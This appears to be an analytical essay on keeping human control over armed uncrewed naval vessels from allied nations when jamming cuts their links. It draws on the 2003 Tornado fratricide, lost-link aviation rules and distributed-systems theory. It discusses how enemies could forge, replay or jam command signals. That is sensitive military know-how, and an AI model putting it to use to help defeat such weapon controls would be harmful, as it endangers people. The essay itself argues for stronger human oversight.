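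The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) is the newest of these policies and the least specific. It requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. In an opinion article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, the writer complains that no published doctrine turns these requirements into a standard for commanders. The writer imagines an Australian officer who has 90 seconds to approve a strike recommended by an ally's software and asks the legal adviser, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The writer argues that, in practice, Australians working with allies follow whichever standard the ally has built into the tool, and asks whether lawyers should review such software again when its model changes. For the harbour guard, that would mean telling nation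 B before nation A updates software whose results B1 uses.

NATO's principles of responsible use, which the alliance adopted in 2021 and revised in 2024, call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and clear human responsibility. They also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. If jamming cut a vessel off from its operators, the vessel would have to detect its own fault and stop.

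Two commanders could follow these policies in good faith and give A1 different orders at 09:55. A British commander could plausibly let it fire on an approved class of uncrewed boats, inside a marked area, until its lease expired. A German commander might let it finish attacks on boats that an operator had already selected but not start new ones. Under the British orders, A1 would fire at 10:25 on a boat that had first appeared during the jamming. Under the German orders, it would try to block the boat instead.

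### The loss of Tornado ZG710

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot missile battery was tracking a Royal Air Force Tornado as it descended towards Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The battery's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, heading straight for the crew. They sent an electronic challenge, received no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

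According to the UK Ministry of Defence's summary, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the RAF Board of Inquiry identified eight contributory factors, five of them on the Patriot side.

The challenge came from an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The Tornado's encrypted mode had passed a check before engine start, but the Board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation was a power failure that produced no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

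The Patriot computer classified missiles by flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The Board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, to match the known Iraqi threat. Because a missing IFF reply counted towards a hostile classification, a fault in the aircraft's own equipment made it look more like an enemy.

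The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached their battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had voice and data links of its own. They therefore lacked the wider air picture, which the Board thought would have made them more likely to recognise the track as friendly. The poor connection might also have made it harder for them to get the missing IFF codes.

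The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and it focused on generic threats instead of Iraqi ones or false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. They followed their rules of engagement, but the Board judged those rules not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft.

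The remaining factors concerned routes and instructions. The Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, but the procedure's planners had not accounted for where the Patriot missiles could reach. The crew could use the procedure for aircraft with failed IFF only if they knew about the failure, and the written instructions on flying without IFF were misleading. Command was also divided between the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had tactical control of all air defence, and the land commander in Kuwait, who had operational command of the Army's batteries. The officer who reviewed the inquiry recommended better liaison between the two.

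DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that a parallel American investigation by US Central Command blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification. It found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed their procedures and rules. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had obeyed the rules, but went further in criticising the rules themselves.

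The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, then examined Patriot's performance in the whole war. It counted three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot, which killed three aircrew, and warned that the data were often too sparse to establish exact causes. The encrypted IFF mode had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. A battery could be "very much alone", with weak links even to its battalion. The panel also called the operating protocol "largely automatic". That protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but in this war Patriot engaged ballistic missiles only nine times, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

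With more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile, an automatic classifier that wrongly labels one friendly flight in 1,000 as hostile raises at least four false alarms for every missile. A busy harbour has the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Reading the Patriot case today

A Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado, though later accounts sometimes suggest that the weapon fired by itself. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system had been in "autonomous mode", but the Board used "autonomous" for a battery working without its normal connection to headquarters. SpaceNews summarised the panel's report as saying that Patriot systems had been "given too much autonomy", which is closer to the panel's complaint about automatic operation. But the panel covered three incidents together, and its public summary doesn't establish how much each shortfall contributed to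 the Tornado's loss.

McCarthy later analysed the case in an MIT thesis using STAMP, a method for finding failures of control across a whole organisation. The method suits this accident because nearly everyone followed procedure. Automation did contribute, since the software supplied the false label and the training encouraged the crew to believe it.

The case also shows a weakness in nation B's caveat. The Patriot had human operators, and they approved the mistake. An operator from nation B who can see only what B1 reports, and has a minute to decide, might do the same. Nation B should require an operator to be present and specify what the operator must be able to see, such as a live image and a second source.

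### What allied trials have shown

AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States, has run the most relevant trials. At Upavon in England in April 2023, drones from the three countries worked together to find and track military vehicles. Engineers retrained recognition models while the drones were in flight and exchanged models between countries. This was an advance in sharing models, but a drone cut off from its allies couldn't receive the new one.

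The TORVICE trial, held in South Australia later that year, came closer to the harbour problem. Teams subjected British and American robotic ground vehicles to electronic and laser attack, and interfered with their navigation and timing. The governments published the aims in more detail than the results, and gave no figures for how often a vehicle that lost contact with its operator stayed within its limits. The AUKUS exercises known as Maritime Big Play have brought the three navies' uncrewed vessels together to operate and share data, which requires a communications link.

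In 2025 NATO began Task Force X in the Baltic, where uncrewed surface vessels joined crewed ships in watching for threats to undersea cables. REPMUS, a large annual exercise in Portugal, lets allied navies test whether their uncrewed systems can work together. These efforts are good evidence that allies can share a surveillance picture, but they provide little public evidence about armed vessels from two countries operating without contact with either country.

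Common standards help with control while the link works. NATO's STANAG 4586, written for uncrewed aircraft, defines five levels of interoperability. At the first level, an ally receives sensor data indirectly, and at the second it receives the data directly. The third level adds control of the sensors or other payload, the fourth adds control of the aircraft in flight, and the fifth adds launch and recovery. A government could use these levels to describe what it is lending, but it would still have to decide whether an ally may use a weapon, and for how long after the link fails.

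National rules for the vessels are unfinished too, and the British ministry is still working with its maritime regulator on how to regulate and classify them (Allison, 2026, *Rules for Navy uncrewed surface vessels make progress*). Britain also plans a Digital Targeting Web to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across its forces, partly to work better with NATO. According to RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web*, the web's success depends on aligning organisations and trust as well as technology.

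### The terms for B1

The simplest way to resolve conflicting limits is to apply the stricter one. If the allies did this across the whole force, nation B's caveat would cover all five vessels. Every B operator works ashore, so nobody could fire during the 40 minutes. Applying each nation's limits only to its own vessels restricts the force much less, because A1, A2 and A3 can still fire until 10:30. The weak point is the group {A3, B2}, which has no vessel able to fire if A3 breaks down. Nation B could reduce that risk by putting an operator in a crewed boat close enough to reach B2 through the jamming.

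The stricter rule still makes sense for actions the two nations carry out together. If B1 supplies the position that A1 uses to aim, nation B has helped with the attack even though B1 never fired. A state that knowingly helps another commit an unlawful act can share responsibility for it. The two nations therefore need to define "may not engage" more exactly before the vessels sail.

| Action | Term for B1 during the outage |
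|---|---|
| Watch, record and warn | Allowed throughout |
| Report a contact to A1 | Allowed as a warning, with position, time, label and confidence |
| Send data precise enough to aim A1's weapon | Forbidden unless a B operator approves |
| Block a craft | Allowed in the approaches under nation B's own rules, even if A1 made the request |
| Fire | Forbidden without a B operator who can see the target |
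| Carry a renewal or revocation to A1 | Allowed if the shore signed the message; B1 can't issue or alter one |

The ban on aiming data means A1 may lose a shot when a ferry blocks its camera, even if B1 has a clear view. Nation B might accept a narrower ban that allows such data for a boat an operator selected before the jamming began.

Only officers whom nation A has named should renew the leases of A's vessels, because renewal extends the vessels' authority. The duty officers of both nations could have the power to revoke a lease, since that reduces authority. Whoever first learns of a rescue craft could then revoke the lease without looking for a colleague from the other country. Nation A would have to accept that an ally could disarm its vessels by mistake, and that an enemy could do so deliberately by forging either officer's message. If it can't accept that, it should at least promise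 to have an officer on watch who can revoke a lease within a minute.

Nation B's loan of its vessels also needs an expiry time. An older US Army manual, *FM 3-06.11*, tells planners to decide in advance what happens if a member leaves a coalition unilaterally. If nation B withdrew at 10:15, the news would not reach B1. A loan that expired automatically at, say, noon would at least limit how long B1 kept serving a coalition its government had left.

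Every allied vessel also needs to keep a minimum record that both nations can read. It should include timestamped entries for the vessel's position, its contacts and their labels, the permissions it held, the messages it received and any use of force. Nation A can keep its raw images and recognition software secret in routine exchanges. But the two governments should agree which of those secrets investigators may see after a death, because they can't tell from a label alone why A1 mislabelled a launch as an attack boat.

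Allies also need to agree on identification codes in advance, as the Patriot battery's missing codes showed. If the vessels' codes change at 10:15, during the outage, and new ones come only from shore, A1 and B1 may stop recognising each other. Both vessels should sail with enough codes to last through the outage.

The Tornado inquiries are a reasonable model for an investigation. The British and Americans investigated in parallel but shared information openly, and the RAF Board had witness statements from both countries. The Board said it could not have established such an accurate picture without the US Army's help. It also recommended that British liaison officers follow up on what the Americans did after their own report, since Britain could not order changes to an American battery.

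In the harbour, nation A would hold the log of the vessel that fired, while B1, in the same group, may have recorded the engagement from outside that vessel. The agreement should require both nations to preserve their records as soon as contact returns and give joint investigators copies within a fixed time, perhaps 24 hours. Each government would still discipline its own people, because it keeps full command of them. If the governments wait until someone has died to negotiate the exchange of evidence, each will be deciding whether to release a record that might incriminate its own officers.

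## Detecting that contact is lost

Every term that allies agree on for an outage depends on each vessel detecting that the outage has begun. No vessel can be certain that it has, because it can observe only that an expected message has not arrived.

### Why silence is ambiguous

Suppose the command post sends A1 a short signal every ten seconds, and the one due at 10:00:10 doesn't come. It may be late, or noise may have garbled it. An enemy may be jamming A1's receiver or may have destroyed the command post, or the staff may have switched off their transmitter to hide their location. A1 receives nothing in any of these cases, so it can't identify the cause from the missing signal alone.

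Computer networks have the same problem. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) studies networks with no upper limit on how long a message can take, where it is inherently difficult to tell a crashed computer from one that is only "very slow". The paper proposes giving each computer a failure detector, a program that lists the other computers it suspects of having crashed. A detector can make mistakes and correct them, and two detectors can have different lists at the same time.

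A good detector needs completeness, meaning it eventually suspects every computer that has crashed, and accuracy, which limits how often it suspects working ones. It could easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every computer, or accuracy alone by suspecting none. In practice, each computer broadcasts an "is-alive" message at intervals, and the detector suspects any computer whose message is overdue. If the message then arrives, the detector stops suspecting that computer and allows it more time in future.

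In Chandra and Toueg's algorithms, a detector that is constantly wrong can stop the computers from reaching a decision, but it can't make them reach conflicting ones. The harbour guard needs a similar property. If A1 wrongly concludes that it has lost contact, it may become less useful for a while, but the mistake must never give it a permission it didn't already have. A1's lease meets this requirement because its 30 minutes run from the last verified renewal, regardless of the detector's output.

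At sea, jamming destroys messages and a silent command post may return after 40 minutes, but the paper assumes that channels are reliable and that crashed computers never recover. Allowing more time after each mistake is also risky when an enemy can cause the mistakes. A series of short dropouts could make A1 wait longer and longer before reacting, so its time limit needs a fixed maximum.

The ambiguity is greater when the command post can move and hide. A US carrier strike group first sailed with an uncrewed surface vessel in October 2026, and Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* raises the question of what happens to such drones if an enemy sinks their controlling ship. From the loss of signal alone, a drone cannot tell whether the ship has sunk or its captain has ordered radio silence. The captain can announce a planned silence beforehand, but if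 an enemy sinks the ship during that period, the drones will not react until the period ends.

### The two generals problem

Acknowledgements, in which each side confirms what it has received, aren't enough, as a puzzle known as the two generals problem shows. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a version in which two generals camp on separate hills with an enemy in the valley between them. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. Neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

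1. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn." It arrives, but A can't tell that it has, so A will not attack yet.
2. General B sends back an acknowledgement. It also arrives, but B can't tell that it has, and B knows that A will not attack without it.
3. A acknowledges the acknowledgement, and now A is the one who can't tell whether the last message arrived.

Sending more messages can't solve the problem, however many the generals send. If any plan worked, there would be one that needed the fewest deliveries. It would need at least one, because otherwise B would never hear of the attack. Whoever sends the last message can't tell whether it arrives, and so must attack either way. Since the generals attack together or not at all, the receiver must also attack either way. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a plan with one fewer delivery would work, which contradicts the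 assumption that this plan needed the fewest. The proof holds even on a night when every message gets through, because it requires only that messages could be lost.

Suppose the command post orders A1 to change from "may fire" to "hold fire". A1 obeys and sends an acknowledgement. When it arrives, the staff know which mode A1 is in, but A1 can't tell that they know. Each further message that arrives adds one layer of certainty, so after a few messages both sides can be sure of the mode and sure that the other is sure. But whoever sent the latest message can't tell whether it arrived, so some doubt always remains at the next layer. No procedure could guarantee that the two change over together or not at all, because that would require infinitely many layers, which Halpern and Moses call common knowledge.

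The design should therefore be safe when A1 and the staff disagree. A1 should hold fire as soon as a valid order to do so arrives, without waiting for a reply. The staff should always assume the more dangerous mode, treating A1 as armed from the moment they transmit a permission until A1 acknowledges its withdrawal or the lease runs out. The two sides may still disagree for several minutes, but the staff will err by keeping a rescue craft away from a vessel that has already stopped firing.

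Setting rules before the vessels leave the quay avoids much of the problem. Halpern and Moses observe that members of a group can share knowledge because they all had it when they joined, and Halpern's later paper, *A computer scientist looks at game theory*, notes that the puzzle assumes the generals have no initial plan of attack. The harbour guard, unlike the generals, has a plan. If all five vessels sail with the rule that permission to fire lapses after 30 minutes, the rule takes effect even if no message gets through.

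### How many missed signals to allow

A signal every ten seconds makes 360 an hour. Suppose ordinary noise destroys 20 per cent of them, each independently of the rest, and A1 declares contact lost after three misses in a row. A false alarm then requires one received signal followed by three misses, so the number per hour is:

360 × 0.8 × 0.2³ ≈ 2.3

The factor of 0.8 makes each run of misses count only once. If A1 waits for six misses, the figure falls to 360 × 0.8 × 0.2⁶, or about 0.02, which is one false alarm every 54 hours. But waiting for six misses delays detection by another 30 seconds, in which a boat at 30 knots covers a quarter of a nautical mile.

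Jamming breaks this calculation because it destroys signals in bursts. Suppose the average loss is still 20 per cent, but a signal that follows a lost one has an 80 per cent chance of being lost too. (To keep the same average, a signal that follows a received one must then have a 5 per cent chance of loss.)

| Misses in a row before A1 declares contact lost | Delay | False alarms per hour, independent losses | False alarms per hour, losses in bursts |
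|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 seconds | 2.3 | 9.2 |
| 6 | 60 seconds | 0.02 | 4.7 |
| 12 | 2 minutes | About one in 97 years | 1.2 |

Waiting for six misses instead of three cuts false alarms by a factor of 125 when losses are independent, but only by about half when losses come in bursts. An engineer who measured the average loss and assumed independence would expect a false alarm every two days and get one every 13 minutes.

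An enemy can also choose which signals to block. If a jammer lets every sixth signal through, A1 never counts six misses in a row, so it never declares contact lost even though 83 per cent of the signals are missing. A1 should also declare contact lost when fewer than eight of the last 20 signals have arrived. When the usual 20 per cent of signals are lost, this rule adds about one false alarm every 400 hours, and it would detect the jamming in a little over two minutes.

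The alarms during bursts are arguably not false, since the link really is down for a minute or so. Civil aviation instead bases its time limit on how long an aircraft can safely fly while its pilot is unable to intervene. A 2020 working paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency, proposed limits of 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and four minutes elsewhere, according to Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*. A harbour commander could likewise set a shorter limit when the ferries are running.

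### Modes instead of a single switch

Links often degrade before they fail completely. Sakakeeny and colleagues compare this to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, when some speech still gets through but not enough for a conversation. ICAO's standards, which the Civil Aviation Authority of Fiji's *Aeronautical Telecommunications, Vol VI* (2025) reproduces in draft, therefore define three states. In the nominal state, the pilot can actively manage the flight. In the decision state, the link is interrupted, but not yet for long enough to count as lost. If the interruption lasts longer, the link enters the lost state. Silence, long delays and corrupted data all count as interruptions.

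The harbour guard needs more modes because its vessels carry weapons.

| Mode | When A1 enters it | What A1 does |
|---|---|---|
| Connected | At least 14 of the last 20 signals arrived; after "Cut off", an officer must also approve | Works under supervision |
| Doubtful | Three misses in a row | Tries its backup link and starts no task that needs an operator |
| Cut off | Six misses in a row, or fewer than eight of the last 20 signals received | Follows its lost-contact orders and may fire only within its lease |
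| Lease expired | 30 minutes after the last verified renewal | Warns and obstructs, but does not fire |

A graded response makes frequent false alarms tolerable. A1 will enter "Doubtful" more than twice an hour on an ordinary day, but in that state it only tries another radio and puts off a few tasks.

The gap between the eight-signal and 14-signal thresholds keeps A1 from repeatedly switching modes. With a single threshold of ten, a link that hovered around that level could change A1's mode every few seconds. After a complete outage, A1 needs at least 14 signals to recover, which takes more than two minutes. When the jamming ends at 10:40, the staff can use that time to send the 10:20 revocation. A stricter requirement would give them longer but might keep A1 cut off on a normal day. At the ordinary 20 per cent loss, the link meets the 14-signal standard only about 91 per cent of the time.

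The aviation standards also require the remote pilot to act before an aircraft leaves the lost state, just as A1 needs an officer's approval after an outage.

### Links that work in one direction

A radio link consists of an uplink, which carries orders to the vehicle, and a downlink, which carries its status back. The FAA's *5-2-9 Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016), a notice to American air traffic controllers, treats the failure of either as a lost link. But for an armed vessel, it matters a great deal which of the two has failed.

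A jammer drowns out the signals arriving at a receiver. If it is close to A1, A1 may receive nothing from the shore while the shore still receives A1's pictures. The staff could then watch A1 approach contact 7 and be unable to stop it. If the jammer is close to the command post, A1 may receive orders but its replies may not get through. The staff can still recall A1 or revoke its authority, and they should keep repeating the message because they can't tell whether it has arrived.

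Renewing a lease over a one-way link is riskier because an officer who receives nothing from A1 can't see what its sensors detect. A1 should therefore accept such a renewal only if the officer states that another source, such as a shore radar, has recently shown the approaches.

Both sides also need to work out which direction has failed. Every signal can include the serial number of the last signal received from the other side. If A1 keeps receiving an old number from the shore, its own transmissions are not getting through.

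### False recalls, replayed orders and forged renewals

An enemy who can imitate the command post's signals doesn't need to jam them. A false recall could clear the harbour entrance before an attack, and a forged renewal could keep A1 armed after its commander wanted it to stop. Imitating the ten-second signals would hide the loss of contact.

Authentication makes forgery much harder. With a digital signature, a computer ashore uses a secret key to calculate a code from each message, and A1 uses a matching public key to check it. If anyone without the secret key alters a message or writes a new one, the check fails. A1 carries only the public key, so an enemy who captures the vessel can't use that key to sign orders to the others.

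A replayed order passes this check because it is a copy of a genuine one. Each message therefore needs a serial number, and A1 should reject any number it has already accepted. But an enemy might record a renewal while jamming A1's receiver and transmit it 20 minutes later, when its number would still be new to A1. A renewal should therefore have a fixed end time ("until 10:30") rather than a duration ("for 30 minutes"), so that a late copy adds no time. Other orders that arrive late, by accident or design, need similar checks.

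According to an ITU conference document, ICAO has developed requirements for aircraft links that cover authentication, integrity, protection against replay, confidentiality and access control.

These measures establish that someone used the right key, but not that the person was authorised or that an authorised person was right. If an enemy deceives the officer on watch with a false radar picture, A1 will receive a valid order based on it. Authentication also can't get a message through jamming.

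A1 should refuse a recall that fails the check, record it and ask for confirmation. Holding fire may be the safer mistake, but if A1 obeyed such recalls, anyone with a transmitter could disarm the guard at once, whereas a jammer has to keep working for 30 minutes. Refusing them means A1 will sometimes ignore a real officer whose equipment has lost its key. Giving revocations their own key reduces that risk, because more officers can safely hold a key that only disarms vessels.

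### What uncrewed aircraft do when the link fails

Uncrewed aircraft usually follow a route that their operators programmed before take-off. Under the FAA's notice, a lost-link procedure should include at least the route, its altitudes, the points where the aircraft circles, how people will communicate, and places to end the flight deliberately if recovery is not feasible. Some aircraft also change their transponder code to 7400 to alert controllers that no pilot is in control. Britain has adopted the same code, according to Flightradar24's *Squawk 7400*.

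When an aircraft loses its link, predictability matters more than cleverness, because controllers have to move other traffic out of its way. Sakakeeny and colleagues describe guidance under which an arriving aircraft flies to the last point that controllers cleared it to, joins the published approach and lands. An aircraft generally stays on its existing route for a set period after it declares the link lost, to give everyone else time to react. A1 should be equally predictable, since a ferry captain can't steer around a vessel that turns without warning.

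The international rules are still incomplete. ICAO adopted its link standards in 2021, to apply from 26 November 2026. *Report of the IFATCA Representative on the ICAO Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems* (Diotalevi, 2026) describes a recommendation to postpone the related operating rules until November 2030. It also describes a planned warning to military pilots that an aircraft's collision-avoidance system stays active after the aircraft loses its link, so it may steer away from anyone who tries to intercept it. A1 might likewise steer away from a crewed boat sent to stop it, unless its software can recognise that boat.

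### The Nogales crash

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, was patrolling the Mexican border for US Customs and Border Protection when its pilot's console froze. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter from the American board that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident.

The pilot switched control to the console next to it, which a camera operator had been using. The lever that had set the camera's iris on that console now controlled the fuel valve, and it was in the position that shut off the fuel. A checklist included matching the levers before switching, but the pilot didn't consult it.

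When the engine stopped, the aircraft shut down several systems to save its battery, including its satellite link and transponder, so controllers could no longer track it. The pilot could see that it was losing height but not why. According to FlightGlobal, he shut down the ground control station so that the aircraft would begin its lost-link procedure, which called for a climb to 15,000 feet.

The aircraft turned onto its lost-link route but could not climb without an engine. It sank too low for a direct radio link, and attempts to regain contact failed. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, and nobody was hurt. The recorded data indicated that the second console had been working all along. If the pilot had diagnosed the problem quickly, he should have been able to restart the engine.

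The NTSB blamed the missed checklist and the absence of a required instructor, but found serious faults in the lost-link procedure too. The route designers had no standard method for keeping the routes away from homes. Pilots did not know where the aircraft would go first, and the operator had not told controllers about changes. If the link never returned, the aircraft would fly a loop until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along it. The board called for a safe zone for crash landings and a way to restart the engine without a direct radio link.

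A lost-link procedure can also fail on an otherwise working aircraft. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington instead of returning to base as programmed. FlightGlobal reported that the operators regained control from another ground station and that the Navy blamed a software anomaly.

The Predator's procedure covered only a failure of the link. A1's orders have the same gap if they tell it to block a channel, because a collision or a hit could disable its engine and radio together. A1 needs a separate procedure for when it can't move. It should make its weapon safe, drop anchor if it can, and use its remaining battery power to keep its lights and identification signal on so that other vessels can avoid it.

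## Coordinating the systems that can still reach one another

The jamming at 10:00 cut A1 off from the shore but not from A2 and B1. These three can still share sightings and divide up the work, and so can A3 and B2 on the other side of the split. But both groups guard the same harbour and draw on the same six engagements, so one group's decisions can conflict with the other's. Database engineers face this problem when a network failure separates two copies of the same records. According to *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015), they knew by the 1970s that making several copies behave like one can mean delaying work until the network recovers.

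### The CAP theorem

In 2000 the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that a networked service must trade consistency, availability and partition tolerance against one another. Gilbert and Lynch proved a version of this idea two years later and restate it in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*.

*Consistency* means each operation appears to happen at a single instant, as though one computer had handled every request in turn. *Availability* means every request eventually gets a response, however late. *Partition tolerance* means the service keeps its guarantees even when the network delays or loses messages between its computers. The theorem is that a service whose network can lose messages cannot guarantee both consistency and availability for a shared record that its users can read and change.

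The harbour example illustrates the proof. Suppose the five vessels keep a shared count of the engagements they have used. After the split, no message crosses between the groups, so A1 receives the same signals whether A3 fires once or not at all. If A2 asks A1 for the count, A1 can either answer and risk being wrong or wait for contact to return. Better software wouldn't help, because A1 has no information about whether A3 fired.

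At sea, an enemy with a jammer decides whether the network is partitioned. While a partition lasts, the designer has to give up either consistency or availability. This is a narrower choice than the common summary of the CAP theorem, which is that a designer can have any two of three properties.

However, the choice can differ from one operation to the next. Gilbert and Lynch describe online shops whose carts always respond, even if they occasionally lose an update, but whose billing records must be correct. A harbour guard can divide its actions in the same way.

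| Action | During a split | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Watch, record and report | Always available | Two records of one boat do no harm |
| Avoid collisions | Always available | Waiting is the greater danger |
| Warn or block a craft | Available in each group | Duplicated effort is wasteful but rarely harmful |
| Redraw the patrol sectors | Only with a majority of the five vessels | Two rival plans could leave a gap |
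| Fire | Only within limits fixed before the split | The groups could exceed the total or fire on the same craft |
| Widen any permission | Never | A person has to decide |

If sensor data is available everywhere, some of it will be old, so each report should show how old it is. A track that A3 last updated at 09:59 is still useful to A1 at 10:05, provided A1's software doesn't treat it as A3's current data.

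### How a majority agrees

The vessels need to reach consensus on the sector plan. In computer science, this means that every member eventually decides, all members make the same decision, and that decision is one a member proposed. In 1985 Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no method can guarantee all three if messages can take any length of time and even one computer may crash. Practical methods therefore guarantee that members never make conflicting decisions, but members may sometimes reach no decision. Gilbert and Lynch add that consensus is possible if fewer than half the members crash and the network eventually delivers messages on time for long enough.

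The best-known methods are Paxos, which Leslie Lamport published in 1998, and Raft, which Diego Ongaro and John Ousterhout designed in 2014 to be easier to understand than Paxos. With Raft, the harbour guard would change its sectors as follows.

1. The vessels elect a leader for a numbered term. Each vessel votes once per term, and the winner needs three of the five votes.
2. The leader sends out a proposed change, such as "A2 takes the northern approach".
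3. Each vessel that receives the proposal stores it and replies.
4. Once three of the five vessels (including the leader) have stored the change, it is final, and the leader announces it.

The method works because any two groups of three vessels out of five share at least one vessel. To finalise a conflicting plan, a second group would have to include a vessel that has already recorded the first plan, and Raft's voting rules stop that vessel from voting for a candidate whose record is out of date.

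During the jamming, {A1, A2, B1} has three votes and can redraw the sectors. {A3, B2} has only two, so it keeps to the last agreed plan. If A3 was the leader at 10:00, it can no longer finalise anything, and A1, A2 and B1 elect a replacement after a short time without hearing from it.

A majority always means three of the original five vessels, however many are in reach. If B1 breaks down at 10:15, A1 and A2 also lose the power to change the plan. If the vessels split into groups of two, two and one, no group could change it. The command post doesn't need a vote, because its orders override the vessels' decisions. Giving it one would raise the majority to four of six, and no group of vessels in this example could act.

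Requiring a majority prevents two rival new plans, but A3 and B2 are still following the old plan, so the new one has to work alongside it. For example, A1's group can close a gap in its own waters, but it can't send A2 into A3's sector on the assumption that A3 has left. Because A3 and B2 stay put, the others can predict roughly where they are.

### Votes that only narrow authority

If three vessels can agree on a sector plan, they could use the same procedure to agree that a new kind of boat is hostile, or that the lease should run for another ten minutes. They shouldn't be able to decide either of those things this way, because consensus guarantees only that the members adopt the same proposal, not that the proposal is right or that anyone had the authority to make it.

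In this force, nation A's three vessels form a majority by themselves. If votes could widen authority, A1, A2 and A3 could override nation B's caveat in the first outage by voting to let B1 fire. A flaw in their shared software could also determine the result of the vote. An enemy with directional jammers can influence which vessels vote together.

A rule against widening authority could lead to deaths. Suppose boats of an unfamiliar type are heading for a crowded ferry terminal, all three vessels detect explosives on the boats' decks, and nobody ashore can answer. The commander can prepare for this before the vessels sail by signing a conditional permission, which takes effect only if at least two vessels with different sensors detect specified signs of an attack. The vessels then vote only on whether the condition holds, since a named person has already decided what they may do if it does.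 An enemy may still try to stage the condition, so the commander should write few of these permissions.

Narrowing authority shouldn't need a majority. If B1 detects people on a craft, its warning alone should stop A1 and A2 from firing on that craft. A1 can still obstruct it. A faulty vessel could wrongly report people on every attack boat, so each warning should cover only one craft. Restrictions are also easy to combine. If each group adds some during the outage, the force can apply them all afterwards, whatever order they arrive in.

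### Which rules hold without contact

Some rules can be maintained during a partition without any communication, and *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives a test for identifying them, called invariant confluence. An invariant is a condition that must hold at all times. Two groups can act without coordinating if, whenever they start from the same valid state and each obeys the invariant as far as it can tell, their combined result is also valid. Bailis and colleagues prove that if some combination breaks the invariant, no system can preserve it without coordination while still responding to every request and eventually bringing the records together.

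| Rule | What the two groups might do | Safe without contact? |
|---|---|---|
| Every log entry has a unique number | Each vessel puts its own name in front (A1-1, A1-2) | Yes |
| No vessel exceeds its own share of engagements | Each vessel checks its own count | Yes |
| The force makes at most six engagements | Each group makes four | No |
| At least one vessel guards the harbour mouth | A1 and A3 both leave, each expecting the other to stay | No |
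| Nobody fires on a craft that any vessel has logged as civilian | A3 logs contact 7 as civilian and A1 fires on it | No |

The last rule is the one that failed at 10:25. The violation appears only when someone reads the two groups' logs together.

A designer can often replace an unsafe rule with a stricter one that each vessel can check alone. For example, to keep the harbour mouth guarded, the commander can name A3 as the vessel that may not leave. Replacing the civilian rule this way would be much more restrictive, because A1 would have to hold fire on every craft that the other group might have seen, which in a small harbour means nearly all of them.

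The test is practical for large systems. Bailis and colleagues applied it to a standard benchmark modelled on a wholesale supplier and found that ten of the benchmark's twelve rules needed no coordination. The other two required order numbers to run in sequence. But the test covers only the rules designers write down. If nobody states that two vessels must not fire towards each other, the test will not find the problem.

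### Dividing the six engagements

The ceiling of six applies to the total, so systems that can't communicate could exceed it together. An older database technique called escrow divides such a total into local limits. *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (Balegas, Serra and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a counter that stands at 40 and must not fall below 10, which leaves 30 permitted subtractions. Three copies of the database receive ten each, and each may use its ten without asking the others. No copy can exceed its share, so the total can't exceed 30.

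For the harbour guard, the commander gives two engagements each to A1, A2 and A3 and none to B1 and B2, which may not fire without a B operator. The total is at most 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 however the network splits, even if all five vessels lose contact with one another.

The cost is unused allowance. If every attack boat comes past A1, A1 stops firing after two engagements while four remain unused elsewhere. Suppose six boats attack, each equally likely to enter the sector of A1, A2 or A3, and each takes one engagement to stop. The chance that a given vessel meets no boats is 64/729, and the chance that it meets exactly one is 192/729. It uses both its engagements otherwise, so the average number the three vessels use is:

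3 × (2 − 2 × 64/729 − 192/729) ≈ 4.7

With a shared count, they could have used all six engagements. Dividing the allowance therefore reduces the number they can use in such an attack by about 1.3 on average, and by more if the enemy concentrates on one side. A commander who expects a concentrated attack can divide the six unevenly, but has to do so before the link fails.

Balegas and colleagues also let one copy pass some of its allowance to another. The giver subtracts the amount before sending it, so a lost message can waste allowance but never duplicate it. A2 could pass an engagement to A1 this way, and the total would stay within six. But A1 would then have more authority than its commander gave it, which conflicts with the rule that no vessel hands its permission to another. A commander who wants this flexibility should write it into the order, with a maximum of perhaps three engagements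 per vessel.

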